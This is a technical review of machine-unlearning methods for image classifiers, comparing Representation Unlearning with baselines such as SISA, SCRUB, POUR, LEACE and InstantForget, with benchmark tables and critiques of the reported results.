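"Unlearning in Representation Space with an Information Bottleneck" compares its method with several others. Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set. SISA divides the training data among separate sub-models, so that a deletion requires retraining only the sub-models that used the deleted data. SCRUB trains the network to agree with the original on retained data and disagree with it on the forget set. Bad Teacher uses an incompetent teacher network for the forget set and a competent one for the rest.

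The paper has two versions, with somewhat different numbers. The tables below use the earlier version, and numbers from the conference version are labeled in the text. Each cell gives test accuracy on the retained classes and on the forgotten classes, followed by the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and those of the retrained model. The paper calls this gap cross-entropy, but it is zero for the retrained model itself, so it behaves like a KL divergence.

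| Class forgetting | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 94.1 / 0.0 / 0 | 74.4 / 1.1 / 0 | 59.7 / 0.0 / 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 91.3 / 12.9 / 0.47 | 69.0 / 5.9 / 1.59 | 55.8 / 7.6 / 2.50 |
| SISA | 91.8 / 0.3 / 0.30 | 69.7 / 16.6 / 0.86 | 58.9 / 58.2 / 1.87 |
| SCRUB | 93.1 / 0.0 / 0.31 | 73.3 / 9.9 / 0.79 | 48.9 / 0.0 / 2.11 |
| UNSIR | 91.3 / 14.1 / 0.49 | 72.4 / 18.9 / 0.86 | 46.9 / 46.3 / 4.91 |
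| Bad Teacher | 92.8 / 8.4 / 0.52 | 67.2 / 10.7 / 1.69 | 56.0 / 8.4 / 2.50 |
| **f with retained data** | 93.5 / 1.9 / 0.36 | 73.4 / 0.2 / 0.88 | 58.7 / 0.6 / 1.80 |
| Boundary Shrinking | 83.7 / 11.8 / 1.86 | 52.5 / 20.7 / 3.69 | 47.9 / 22.0 / 4.17 |
| EMMN | 23.3 / 0.0 / 8.51 | 1.2 / 0.0 / 18.78 | 0.5 / 0.0 / 21.77 |
| GKT | 46.6 / 9.0 / 2.41 | 51.2 / 43.6 / 1.21 | 45.5 / 34.0 / 2.20 |
| **f without retained data** | 93.2 / 4.0 / 0.42 | 69.3 / 0.2 / 0.97 | 51.6 / 0.5 / 1.98 |

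When the method has access to retained data, its accuracy on the retained classes is within 1 point of retraining on all three datasets, and its accuracy on the forgotten classes is below 2 per cent. No competing method achieves both on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. SCRUB comes close on CIFAR-100 but still correctly classifies 9.9 per cent of the forgotten photographs, and on Tiny ImageNet it loses about 11 points of accuracy on the retained classes.

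On CIFAR-10 the advantage disappears. SCRUB forgets the class completely, while f leaves 1.9 per cent accuracy on it, and SCRUB's predictions are slightly closer to the retrained model's. But f keeps 0.4 points more accuracy on the retained classes. The conference version also compares against AMUN, which trains on adversarial examples, and NatMU, which blends features of retained photographs into forgotten ones. Both also do better than Representation Unlearning on at least one CIFAR-10 measure.

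According to the paper's text, the method has the smallest gap to the retrained model, but the paper's table supports this only for Tiny ImageNet. SISA and SCRUB have smaller gaps on CIFAR-10, and SISA, SCRUB and UNSIR have smaller gaps on CIFAR-100. Even on Tiny ImageNet, the method's gap is only 0.07 smaller than SISA's, while the reported spread between runs is about 1. It would also help to know the gap between two models retrained from different random seeds. If that were 0.3 on CIFAR-10, a method with a gap of 0.36 would be almost as close to a retrained model as another retrained model is.

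The figures for SISA look wrong, because a model cannot learn to name a class from data it never received. SISA is an exact method, so its sub-models should never have seen the forgotten classes and should recognise them no better than the retrained model does. Yet on Tiny ImageNet, SISA classifies 58.2 per cent of the forgotten photographs correctly, almost the same as for retained classes. The paper nonetheless treats this as a failure of SISA to forget.

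SISA's accuracy on retained classes is also suspiciously high. Each of the 20 sub-models had about 5,000 photographs, or 25 per class, but together they came within 1 point of a network trained on the whole retain set. This is possibly because the sub-models started from the original model's weights, in which case the baseline was not SISA. The comparison with SISA on Tiny ImageNet should therefore be disregarded, and the other baselines should be treated with some caution.

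Without retained data, Representation Unlearning performs far better than the alternatives. EMMN has zero accuracy on the forgotten classes only because it ruins the network, and GKT's accuracy on the retained classes of CIFAR-100 has a spread of 33 points between runs. The zero-shot version of Representation Unlearning does lose accuracy as the datasets get harder, falling below retraining by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, 5.1 on CIFAR-100 and 8.1 on Tiny ImageNet. Neural collapse also weakens in that order across the three networks. In the conference version of the paper, the loss on Tiny ImageNet is smaller, with an accuracy of 54.6 per cent.

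### Results for random forgetting

For random forgetting, Almudévar and Ortega report the success rate of a membership inference attack instead of accuracy on the forget set. They count a method as better the closer this rate is to the retrained model's, rather than to the 50 per cent that guessing gives. Each cell below gives accuracy on the retained training photographs, the attack's success rate, and the gap to the retrained model's predictions on test photographs.

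| Random forgetting | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 100.0 / 53.5 / 0 | 100.0 / 67.1 / 0 | 100.0 / 68.4 / 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 98.2 / 53.4 / 0.31 | 98.5 / 67.1 / 1.43 | 97.8 / 71.6 / 2.15 |
| SISA | 97.8 / 52.9 / 0.20 | 95.7 / 64.7 / 0.77 | 99.7 / 78.6 / 1.25 |
| SCRUB | 99.9 / 55.2 / 0.18 | 100.0 / 72.6 / 0.80 | 54.5 / 49.9 / 1.25 |
| Bad Teacher | 88.7 / 52.9 / 0.85 | 71.5 / 62.2 / 3.28 | 78.3 / 70.1 / 3.71 |
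| **f with retained data** | 100.0 / 55.7 / 0.13 | 99.9 / 74.0 / 0.69 | 100.0 / 80.5 / 1.14 |
| Boundary Shrinking | 95.5 / 54.3 / 0.51 | 29.9 / 55.5 / 7.68 | 55.0 / 63.5 / 5.60 |
| EMMN | 15.0 / 50.3 / 11.50 | 1.2 / 49.8 / 18.73 | 0.5 / 50.1 / 19.01 |
| GKT | 41.3 / 50.7 / 2.55 | 56.0 / 59.6 / 9.27 | 63.3 / 62.8 / 2.05 |
| **f without retained data** | 99.2 / 55.6 / 0.46 | 99.9 / 71.2 / 0.80 | 98.5 / 74.0 / 1.68 |

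The paper describes its attack scores as slightly conservative but close to those of retraining. With retained data, they are above the retrained model's by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10, 6.9 on CIFAR-100 and 12.1 on Tiny ImageNet. Every other method with access to retained data comes closer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning, which just continues training on the retain set and which the paper includes as a naive lower bound, is within 0.1 points on both of these datasets and 3.2 points away on Tiny ImageNet. By the paper's own rule, fine-tuning forgets random photographs better than f does, though it moves the predictions on test photographs further from the retrained model's.

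Unlearning with retained data changed f very little, as the attack's success rates show. In the conference version, the attack on CIFAR-10 succeeds 58.0 per cent of the time against the original model, 57.7 per cent after unlearning with retained data, and 54.2 per cent against the retrained model. Unlearning therefore closes only 0.3 points of the 3.8-point gap between the original and retrained models.

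Tiny ImageNet probably shows the same pattern. The attack score was 81.7 per cent in a separate test with β = 0.0001, where f should be even closer to the identity, compared with 80.5 in the main result with β = 0.001 and 68.4 for retraining. This comparison is rougher because the paper describes the score as the attack's accuracy in one place and in the other as AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. For CIFAR-100, the main result was 74.0 per cent, well above the 67.1 for retraining, as expected if f had changed little there too.

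The formula for random forgetting explains all this. Since f can hardly distinguish forgotten photographs from retained ones, the best f treats them alike and barely changes the representations of either. This also explains the high retained accuracy and small gap in the table. An unchanged copy of the original model would presumably do about as well on both measures.

In the conference version of the paper, the zero-shot method lowers the attack score on CIFAR-10 to 55.3 per cent, about 70 per cent of the way from the original model's score to the retrained model's. But its retention term holds only the class prototypes in place, so f can disturb the features of all real photographs, and accuracy on the retained training photographs fell to 98.8 per cent. The attack may have become less successful because f disturbed the features of the whole training set, not because it removed traces of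 the forget set in particular. Running the same attack on retained photographs would distinguish these explanations, since their score should stay high if forgetting was selective, as it would after retraining.

### Varying β and the number of layers

Almudévar and Ortega repeated the experiments with β set to 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and with zero, one and two hidden layers in f. They judged each setting by how close its predictions were to the retrained model's, and found that 0.001 was consistently about the best value for β. A company that needs unlearning has no retrained model to compare with, so it could not choose β this way. But the same value worked for three datasets and both types of forgetting, which is reassuring.

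In class forgetting, the model forgets a class only partly when β is small. With retained data and β = 0.0001, accuracy on the classes to be forgotten was 33 to 37 per cent on CIFAR-100 and about 45 per cent on Tiny ImageNet. At β = 0.01, it was zero on Tiny ImageNet.

In the zero-shot setting, a deeper f improves forgetting at low β. On CIFAR-100 with β = 0.0001, accuracy on the forgotten classes was 64.2 per cent with a linear f and 0 per cent with two hidden layers. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 49.8 and 4.7 per cent.

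A large β can destroy the model, and deeper versions of f are more prone to this. The table gives accuracy on retained classes or photographs in four of the worst cases.

| Task | β | No hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class forgetting, CIFAR-100, with retained data | 0.1 | 30.7% | 1.0% |
| Random forgetting, Tiny ImageNet, with retained data | 0.01 | 46.8% | 5.7% |
| Random forgetting, CIFAR-100, zero-shot | 0.1 | 83.9% | 2.8% |
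| Random forgetting, Tiny ImageNet, zero-shot | 0.1 | 80.1% | 1.1% |

Class forgetting is much more robust on CIFAR-10. Even at β = 0.1, accuracy on the retained classes stayed above 90.9 per cent when the method used retained data, and the lowest zero-shot accuracy was 88.3 per cent.

The paper presents deeper layers as a way to improve privacy. On Tiny ImageNet, in the zero-shot setting with β = 0.1, the attack score was 78.4 per cent with a linear f and 50.3 per cent with two hidden layers. But the table shows only 1.1 per cent accuracy for the deeper f. The attack probably fails because the model no longer works, as in the test with noisy prototypes.

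### A collapse that the formula does not predict

For random forgetting on CIFAR-10 with retained data, accuracy on the retained photographs was 100 per cent for β up to 0.001 but only 12 to 14 per cent at β = 0.1. Guessing would give 10 per cent. The attack score fell to about 50 per cent as accuracy dropped.

According to the formula, β = 0.1 should move every photograph about 9 per cent of the way to μ. A lead of 10 points would shrink to about 9.1, and almost every prediction would stay the same. The formula would produce near-random answers only if β were far above 1, which would put the photographs so close to μ that small differences between the classes' average scores decided nearly every prediction.

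Class forgetting also seems stronger than the formula suggests. With β = 0.0001, a class at m = 100 should move only halfway to μ, which would change few answers. Yet the network's accuracy on the forgotten classes of CIFAR-100 had already dropped to about half its accuracy on the other classes. In that network, m may be far larger than 100, or the forgetting term may have had more influence during training than β indicates.

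The two terms might be on different scales in the code that produced the results. PyTorch's standard squared-error function, for example, averages over the features, whereas the paper's formulas sum over them. If the code averaged the retention term and summed the forgetting term, the effective β would be 512 times larger in a network with 512 features. A nominal β of 0.1 would then act like 51 and move random photographs 98 per cent of the way to μ, while a nominal 0.001 would act like 0.51 and move them about a third of the way. Since that shift shrinks all photographs alike, it would leave the ranking of classes mostly intact, which matches the experimental results at 0.001.

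This is a guess that fits the pattern, and nothing in the paper confirms it. The published pseudocode sums over the features in both terms, and the missing factor of ½ affects them equally. Different scales would also not explain why two hidden layers did so much worse than none in random forgetting, because the best f is the same at every depth. Unstable training of the deeper layers could explain that, and perhaps the whole collapse. The collapse has no established explanation, but the scaling could be checked in the paper's public code repository.

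The choice matters when applying the method to another network. If the effective weight depends on the number of features, the advice to set β to 0.001 would not carry over from 512 features to 4,096.

### An outside test

No replication of these experiments appears to have been published. The closest work is *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026), which compares eight unlearning methods. One of them, abbreviated "ReprUnl", is probably Representation Unlearning, since the paper cites Almudévar and Ortega's work.

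Dolgova and colleagues removed 20 per cent of CIFAR-100 from a small vision transformer, a different type of network from the three above. After unlearning, they froze the features and trained a new linear head to classify flowers from the Flowers-102 dataset. They also measured how many of the retrained model's features were missing from each unlearned model, where zero means none were missing.

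| | Missing features | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0 | 90.29% |
| Original model | 0.049 | 89.71% |
| ReprUnl | 0.079 | 85.61% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.139 | 79.62% |
| AMUN | 0.151 | 78.00% |

Of the other methods, only IU did better than ReprUnl on either measure. This supports the claim that changing features with a small layer does less damage than retraining many weights. But the original model, with no unlearning, was closer to the retrained model on both measures than ReprUnl was, so by this test ReprUnl moved the features away from the retrained model's.

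The 4-point loss is hard to explain with the linear version of the method. If the removed photographs were a random sample, the best f would shrink all features by 0.1 per cent. Any invertible linear f also preserves the information available to a new linear head. So Dolgova and colleagues may have used a hidden layer or a larger β, or f may have shrunk some directions so much that the new head had trouble learning from them.

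They also consider an unlearned and a retrained model that make identical predictions on a set of photographs but use different features. They prove that if the inner products between the photographs' feature vectors differ between the two models, at least one gradient step on a single example, applied to both heads, will make the predictions diverge. A small gap to retraining straight after unlearning, including any reported above, is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave once a company trains it further.

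The paper also shows a limit on any method with a frozen encoder. In a simple constructed dataset, the full data favour a shortcut, but deleting an arbitrarily small share of the examples makes retraining learn a different feature that the original model never had. A layer placed after a frozen encoder can only recombine what the encoder already computes, so it could not supply such a feature at any value of β.

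## Other transformations of the features: projection, erasure, masking and resetting

Representation Unlearning requires training a transformation layer and choosing β. Several other methods also work on the output of a frozen encoder, but they use a formula or a fixed rule instead of training. A formula is easier to analyse than a trained layer, so some of these methods have proofs, although the proofs usually establish something narrower than forgetting.

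### Removing one class's direction

Le and colleagues presented POUR at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2026. Like the zero-shot version of Representation Unlearning, it relies on neural collapse. The simpler of its two variants, POUR-P, takes a feature vector z and subtracts the part that lies along the forgotten class's weight vector w_u:

z′ = Pz = z − (w_u·z / ‖w_u‖²) · w_u

Apart from z, this needs only one row of the classification head, so a company could apply it without any photographs. If the model has no such head, the average feature vector of the forget set can replace w_u.

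Take a fully collapsed network with four classes, features centred on zero and no biases. Each class's features sit at one corner of a regular tetrahedron, and its weight vector is the same point. Projecting out "ship" sets the third coordinate to zero:

| | Features before | Features after |
|---|---|---|
| Ships | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Cats | (0.94, 0, −0.33) | (0.94, 0, 0) |
| Dogs | (−0.47, 0.82, −0.33) | (−0.47, 0.82, 0) |
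| Lorries | (−0.47, −0.82, −0.33) | (−0.47, −0.82, 0) |

The three retained classes now form an equilateral triangle, as they would in a collapsed network with three classes. Le and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any number of classes.

They build their optimality theorem on this. The theorem assumes that the network has enough capacity, that training with cross-entropy and weight decay continued well past zero error, and that all classes are equally common. It also assumes that the features of each class have a Gaussian distribution around the class mean, with the same variance in every direction. Under these assumptions, picking the nearest projected mean is the best possible classification rule for the retained classes, and the arrangement of their means matches that of a retrained model up to rotation and scale. For the forgotten class, the features shrink to the origin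 as the variance goes to zero, and the predicted probabilities become equal across the retained classes.

The second part leaves out the forgotten class's own score. After the projection, w_u·z′ is zero for every photograph, so "ship" always scores zero. A cat used to score 1 for "cat" and −0.33 for everything else. It now scores 0.89 for "cat", 0 for "ship" and −0.44 for the other two, which puts "ship" second on every retained photograph. "Ship" can't come first, because the four weight vectors sum to zero. The three retained scores therefore also sum to zero, and the highest of them is above zero unless all three are zero.

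With C classes, the projection adds the same amount, w_u·z/(C−1), to every retained class's score, so it changes neither the ranking of the retained classes nor their probabilities relative to one another. Under the theorem's assumptions, POUR-P therefore gives the same answers as the original network would with "ship" removed from the permitted answers. The original network also gives ships equal probabilities across the three retained classes, since a ship scores −0.33 for each of them.

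Biases can upset this. In the earlier example with three classes and the overall mean μ at (6, 2), the biases were −2 for cats, 6.20 for dogs and −4.20 for ships. If we project out "dog", its score is 6.20 for every photograph and no other class scores above −1.60, so the network always answers "dog". Removing "dog" from the list of possible answers would fix this, with or without the projection.

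POUR-P worked well by the usual measures in experiments with a ResNet-18. Each cell gives test accuracy on the retained classes, followed by accuracy on the single forgotten class.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.47% / 95.03% | 77.69% / 92.00% |
| Retrained model | 94.68% / 0% | 76.28% / 0% |
| POUR-P | 94.97% / 0% | 77.65% / 0% |
| POUR-D | 92.86% / 0.37% | 73.44% / 1.00% |

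The half-point gain on CIFAR-10 is to be expected from removing a class from the possible outputs, because a cat image that the network used to mistake for the forgotten class now gets its next-best label. A membership attack on the encoder's features works as well as before, since the encoder hasn't changed.

Le and colleagues also tried POUR-P on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing its features with those of written class names. They removed the direction of one class name from the image features. Accuracy on goldfish fell from 94 to 14 per cent, on bison from 100 to 6, and on fire salamanders from 94 to 22. For the five classes they tested, accuracy on the rest of ImageNet changed by between −0.11 and +2.80 points. The removed class always scores zero, but CLIP's text vectors need not sum to zero, so zero can sometimes still be the highest score. This may be why forgetting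 was incomplete.

The method did more damage in image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel and some classes are much more common than others. Removing the cat class lowered the average overlap between predicted and true regions for the remaining classes from 77.53 to 70.10 per cent.

In the ideal case, the zero-shot version of Representation Unlearning pulls the forgotten class towards the origin, as POUR-P does. Its retention loss keeps the retained prototypes in place, whereas POUR-P shifts each of them by 1/(C−1) of its length, or 11 per cent with ten classes. This shift is harmless because it is the same for every retained class. In practice, the zero-shot version has a hidden layer, needs gradient training, and may stop partway. POUR-P is a single linear formula, which a company can fold into the head by computing WP once. Le and colleagues did not include Representation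 Unlearning among their baselines, so there is no direct comparison.

### Training the projection into the encoder

The other variant, POUR-D, does change the encoder. It starts with a copy θ_s of the original encoder θ and trains the copy on the forget set alone, with the loss

‖θ_s(x) − Pθ(x)‖²

The copy learns to produce projected features for forgotten photographs, so it needs no separate projection step. But the loss has no term for retained photographs, and accuracy on them fell by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by more than 4 on CIFAR-100. On PathMNIST, a collection of microscope images of tissue, retained accuracy fell from 87.49 to 81.09 per cent, and the network still recognised 7.88 per cent of the forgotten class. POUR-P kept retained accuracy at 87.14 per cent on the same dataset and forgot the class completely.

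Le and colleagues also compared features using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score between 0 and 1 that ignores rotation and uniform scaling. On the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, the original network's features had a similarity of 0.26 to those of the retrained model. POUR-D raised this only to 0.31, while fine-tuning on the retain set raised it to 0.63. POUR-D moved the features far from the original ones, to a similarity of 0.23, but hardly towards those of the retrained model. This isn't surprising, because nothing in retraining would put ships at the origin.

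### Hiding a label from linear classifiers

Least-squares concept erasure, the method in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), starts from a set of labeled feature vectors instead of a class's weight vector. The label might be the gender of the person a text describes. The method returns the linear map that prevents linear classifiers from using the features to predict the label, while moving the features as little as possible on average.

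Here, features hide a label, or *linearly guard* it, if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is one such loss. Belrose and colleagues prove that features linearly guard a label exactly when they have the same mean for every value of the label. To show that equal means are sufficient, they use Jensen's inequality, which implies that replacing each feature vector with the mean for its label never raises a linear predictor's expected loss. If the means are all equal, the predictor then receives the same vector every time and can only make a constant guess.

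For unlearning, the label can be membership of the forget set. Let δ be the mean feature vector of the forget set minus that of the retain set, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance matrix of all the features together. With two labels and an invertible Σ, the general formula reduces to

r(z) = z − [ δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ] · δ

This moves the means of both sets to μ. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that with a binary label, LEACE removes at most one direction. The projection is generally not perpendicular to δ because Σ⁻¹ accounts for correlations between features, which lets the map change the features less than an ordinary projection would.

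Under the assumptions of the POUR theorem, δ points along w_u and the features vary equally in all directions in which the class means differ. LEACE and POUR-P are then the same map, so LEACE's guarantee against linear classifiers also applies to POUR-P. When the features have an offset, the two maps differ. LEACE avoids the problem with the biases because it subtracts μ before projecting.

The formula uses only μ, Σ and the sizes of the two sets, not individual retained photographs. A company can calculate δ from these and the forget set. For 512 features, μ and Σ together contain about 132,000 different numbers, or roughly half a megabyte. A company that saved them when it trained the model could use LEACE long after losing the training data, without relying on neural collapse. Belrose and colleagues point out that one can compute these statistics in a single pass over the data.

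The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In the four-class example, the ships end up at the origin and every other photograph at a distance of 0.94 from it. No linear classifier can use this difference, but measuring the length of z′ identifies every ship. Belrose and colleagues suspect that hiding a label from arbitrary nonlinear classifiers without ruining the features is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

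Some linear scores also remain informative. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* observes that a score can still help rank examples by class even when the class means are equal. Suppose a feature is 0 for all ships, −1 for two thirds of the other photographs and 2 for the rest. Both means are zero, but a random ship scores higher than a random other photograph two times out of three.

The guarantee also doesn't determine the original head's predictions. Each class's average score is now the same for ships as for everything else, but an individual ship can still score highest for "ship".

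For random forgetting, the guarantee adds almost nothing, because linear classifiers could barely tell the two sets apart before erasure. LEACE would remove one more or less arbitrary direction out of 512, which would hardly affect a membership attack based on the model's confidence.

LEACE does much better at its original task. Belrose and colleagues applied it to BERT's representations of short biographies. Afterwards, logistic regression could predict the subject's gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the subject's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

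### Full independence from an attribute

To hide a label from every possible predictor, the features must have the same distribution, not just the same mean, for each value of the label. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) achieves this with optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving it as little as possible.

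They split the data by the attribute to be forgotten and map each group separately onto the *barycentre*, the distribution with the smallest weighted average of squared Wasserstein-2 distances to all the groups. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two groups is the smallest average squared distance that the points of one must move to match the distribution of the other.

With a single feature, the map preserves each value's rank within its group. Suppose the feature is spread evenly between 0 and 2 in group A and between 10 and 14 in group B, and the groups are the same size. The barycentre is then spread evenly between 5 and 8. The map is 5 + 1.5x for group A and 5 + 0.75(x − 10) for group B. A transformed value of 6.5 could have come from the middle of either group with equal probability.

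The transformed features have zero mutual information with the attribute, so no predictor, however powerful, can infer anything about the attribute from them. Xu and Strohmer also prove that no other transformation with this property preserves more information about any target, when information is measured conditional on the attribute. This holds because each group's map is invertible, so someone who knows the group can recover the original features exactly. The proof requires the features in each group to have a continuous distribution with finite variance.

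But choosing the right map requires the attribute's value for each input. That value is easy to get if the attribute is a database column, such as gender, but if the attribute is "shows a ship", the deployed model would have to detect whether each new photograph shows a ship before it could hide that information. Independence would also be an odd goal for class forgetting, because the model would have to label ships "cat", "dog" and so on as often as it does all other photographs, whereas a retrained model would mostly label them aeroplanes or lorries.

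Xu and Strohmer state that the solution does not generally apply to forgetting individual data points. In that setting, their label indicates whether an example came from the retained data alone or from a mixture that includes the data to be forgotten. An auditor uses this label to test the model, but the model cannot apply a different map to each group because it never receives the label.

Computing the barycentre is also NP-hard in general, so no efficient exact method is known. Xu and Strohmer's algorithm repeatedly improves an estimate and converges to the barycentre if it has the true transport maps. In their experiment with celebrity photographs, they estimated the maps with neural networks, which makes the independence approximate too.

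### Masking entries of a lookup table

Shah, Träuble and colleagues (2025), in *Low Compute Unlearning via Sparse Representations*, make forgetting easy by changing the network before it learns the task. They put a *discrete key-value bottleneck* after a frozen, pretrained encoder. The bottleneck has 256 lookup tables, each with 4,096 key-value pairs, or about a million pairs in all.

A random projection turns the encoder's output into 256 short vectors, one for each table. In each table, the network finds the key or keys nearest to the vector and retrieves the matching values, which it averages to produce class scores. The keys stay fixed during training, so each photograph changes only the values retrieved for it. As a result, the network mostly stores what it learns about different classes in different entries.

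To make the network forget ships, one runs the ship photographs through it and records which key-value pairs they retrieve. Setting the distance to those keys to infinity stops the network from choosing them, so a ship photograph retrieves the next-nearest keys, whose values mostly belong to other classes. Shah and colleagues tried masking either the pairs that the whole forget set retrieves most often or every pair that a random sample of the set retrieves.

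On CIFAR-10 with a CLIP encoder, they chose the class that the network had learned best. Masking between 170,000 and 180,000 pairs, about a sixth of the total, reduced accuracy on that class from 96.50 per cent to zero. Accuracy on the retained classes rose from 92.61 to 92.94 per cent. With the other version, about 3,000 to 3,400 of the class's 5,000 training photographs were enough.

The first version needs no gradients and took 5 seconds. SCRUB, the teacher-student method from the earlier comparison, took 289 seconds when applied to a linear head on the same encoder. The first version can also use photographs similar to the forget set in its place, because it depends only on which keys they retrieve.

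The method has no formal guarantee and depends on how well the keys separate the classes. Shah and colleagues place the keys using the unlabelled training photographs before ordinary training begins. When they skipped this step, complete forgetting on CIFAR-100 reduced retained accuracy by 13.36 per cent instead of 0.20 per cent. Retained accuracy on CIFAR-100 also began to drop significantly when more than six classes were removed with the sampling version, or more than eight with the other.

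Masking also can't make the network forget an individual photograph. If we mask the keys that one photograph of a cat retrieves, the next-nearest keys will usually belong to other cats, and the network will still classify the photograph as a cat. Shah and colleagues therefore tested a different kind of membership attack, in which the attacker tries to tell a forgotten class from one that the trained part of the network never saw. A perfect defence would reduce the attacker's accuracy to 50 per cent. When the researchers masked pairs until the losses on the two classes were similar, the attacker was right 53.5 per cent of the time, against 51.5 per cent for a version of SCRUB designed for this purpose.

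An existing ResNet has no such table. A company that wants to unlearn this way has to decide so before training.

### Resetting only unusual features

POUR-P, LEACE and the linear version of Representation Unlearning apply the same linear map to every photograph's features, so changing the features of the photographs to be forgotten also changes those of others that vary in the same direction. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) first tests each feature vector and changes only those that fail.

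Yu addresses *backdoors*. An attacker creates one by adding a pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the network learns to predict one particular class, the target, whenever the trigger appears. InstantForget estimates the mean μ and covariance Σ of features from clean photographs and scores each new feature vector z by its squared Mahalanobis distance from μ. If the score exceeds a threshold, the method replaces z with the mean feature vector of clean photographs from all classes except the target. The threshold is the score that 10 per cent of a separate set of clean photographs exceed.

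Yu tested four kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Attack success is the share of triggered photographs from other classes that the network assigns to the target class. The table gives averages over all four triggers.

| Change to the features | Attack success | Accuracy, clean photographs | Accuracy, clean target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 95.4% | 96.9% |
| Flagged ones to the zero vector | 99.8% | 89.0% | 98.4% |
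| Flagged ones to the mean of all clean photographs | 83.1% | 89.0% | 95.8% |
| Flagged ones to the mean of the non-target classes | 7.1% | 89.2% | 84.7% |
| All features to the mean of the non-target classes | 0% | 9.8% | 0% |

Without the test, applying the same reset to every photograph reduces the network to guessing (last row). With the test, clean accuracy drops by about 6 points, mostly because the method also resets nearly 10 per cent of clean photographs.

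The second and third rows are relevant to Representation Unlearning because its two versions pull forgotten features towards these same two points. In Yu's networks, the head nearly always predicts the target class when the features are zero, and usually does so when they are at the overall mean. Poisoning probably exaggerates this, because it ties extra training photographs to the target. But the remedy is simple and worth copying. If Almudévar and Ortega drew their reference batch only from the retain set, the forgetting loss would pull ships towards a mean that excludes ships.

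Yu also gave LEACE clean and triggered versions of the same photographs, and the attack still succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time. Yu attributes this to the trigger's direction being nearly parallel to the target class's weight vector, so that a linear eraser either removes too little to change the prediction or removes so much that the model can no longer recognise the class. The formula for LEACE suggests another reason. LEACE moves the means of both groups to their common mean, which is halfway between them when the groups are equal in size, and the target class may still score highest at that point. Accuracy on clean photographs of the target class rose to 99.6 per cent, which would be expected if LEACE had moved clean photographs towards that class.

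InstantForget's only guarantee concerns false alarms. If n clean photographs set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of q, then with probability at least 1 − a the true rate is at most

q + √( ln(2/a) / 2n )

With q at 10 per cent, 2,000 photographs and a = 0.05, the limit is about 13 per cent. The test is not guaranteed to catch triggered photographs, and it flagged only 10.1 per cent of them in a VGG16 network and 27.2 per cent in an EfficientNet-B0. The reset can also fail. When the attacker trained the network to keep triggered features close to the clean mean, the test flagged 96.9 per cent of triggered photographs, but the attack still succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time. The method also requires knowing which class the attacker chose, and Yu used some triggered photographs to select the settings.

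Yu did not try the method on ordinary class forgetting, but the calculations for a forgotten class at a single point suggest that it could work. If μ and Σ come from the retain set, a forgotten ship's score is the m² in those calculations. Ships at m = 100 would score 10,000, against an average of 512 for retained photographs, so a threshold could probably separate them with very few false alarms. The reset would then move every ship all the way to its destination, instead of 91 per cent of the way, and leave nearly all retained features unchanged, so no β would be needed to balance forgetting against retention.

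Sending all flagged features to one point also destroys the differences between them, which an invertible linear map can't do. But anyone who receives the feature vectors can then spot the flagged photographs, because their vectors are identical.

In random forgetting, the test cannot distinguish the forgotten photographs from the retained ones, because both are equally typical. It could identify the forgotten ones only by using a stored list of their features, but the company would then be keeping a record of data it had agreed to delete.

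The methods differ most in what they need and in what they can forget:

| Method | Data needed | Guarantee | What it can forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| POUR-P | The class's weight vector or mean features | Under complete collapse, equal probabilities over the retained classes | Whole classes |
| POUR-D | The class's weight vector and the forget set | Matches POUR-P's features on the forget set if the loss reaches zero | Whole classes |
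| LEACE | Mean features of both sets and the overall covariance | No linear predictor beats a constant guess under a convex loss | Attributes, and whole classes in part |
| Barycentre | Examples of each group, and the attribute of every later input | Complete independence if the maps are exact | Attributes |
| Key-value masking | The forget set or similar photographs, and a network built for it | None | Whole classes |
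| InstantForget | Labelled clean photographs and the attacker's target class | A limit on false alarms | Backdoor triggers |

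## Information objectives that change the weights or the prompt

A frozen encoder keeps whatever it learned from the forget set. Other researchers use similar information measures to change the encoder's weights or, with language models, only the prompt. Several of their derivations have the same weaknesses as Representation Unlearning, but some avoid them.

### Compressing the weights

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019), Golatkar, Achille and Soatto bounded the information about the forget set that anyone could extract from a network's weights. The bound is a KL divergence between two distributions over weights, one for the unlearned model and one for a model trained without the forget set. They add random noise to the weights to make the two distributions overlap, and a coefficient λ sets how much extra error they accept. The amount of noise added to each weight depends on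 its Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight affects the predictions. Weights that matter little for the retain set get the most noise, which destroys those that mattered only for the forget set. The final network contains this noise, whereas Representation Unlearning assumes noise only in its derivation.

The Unlearning Information Bottleneck of Han and colleagues also works on the weights, θ. It minimises

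β · I(X_r;θ) − I(Y_r;θ)

where X_r now stands for all the retained inputs together and Y_r for their labels. The upper bound on the first term replaces the unknown distribution of the weights with a chosen one, much as the forgetting term in Representation Unlearning replaces p(z′) with r(z′). Han and colleagues also have to assume that examples depend on one another only locally, because they have a single training set from which to estimate an average over many.

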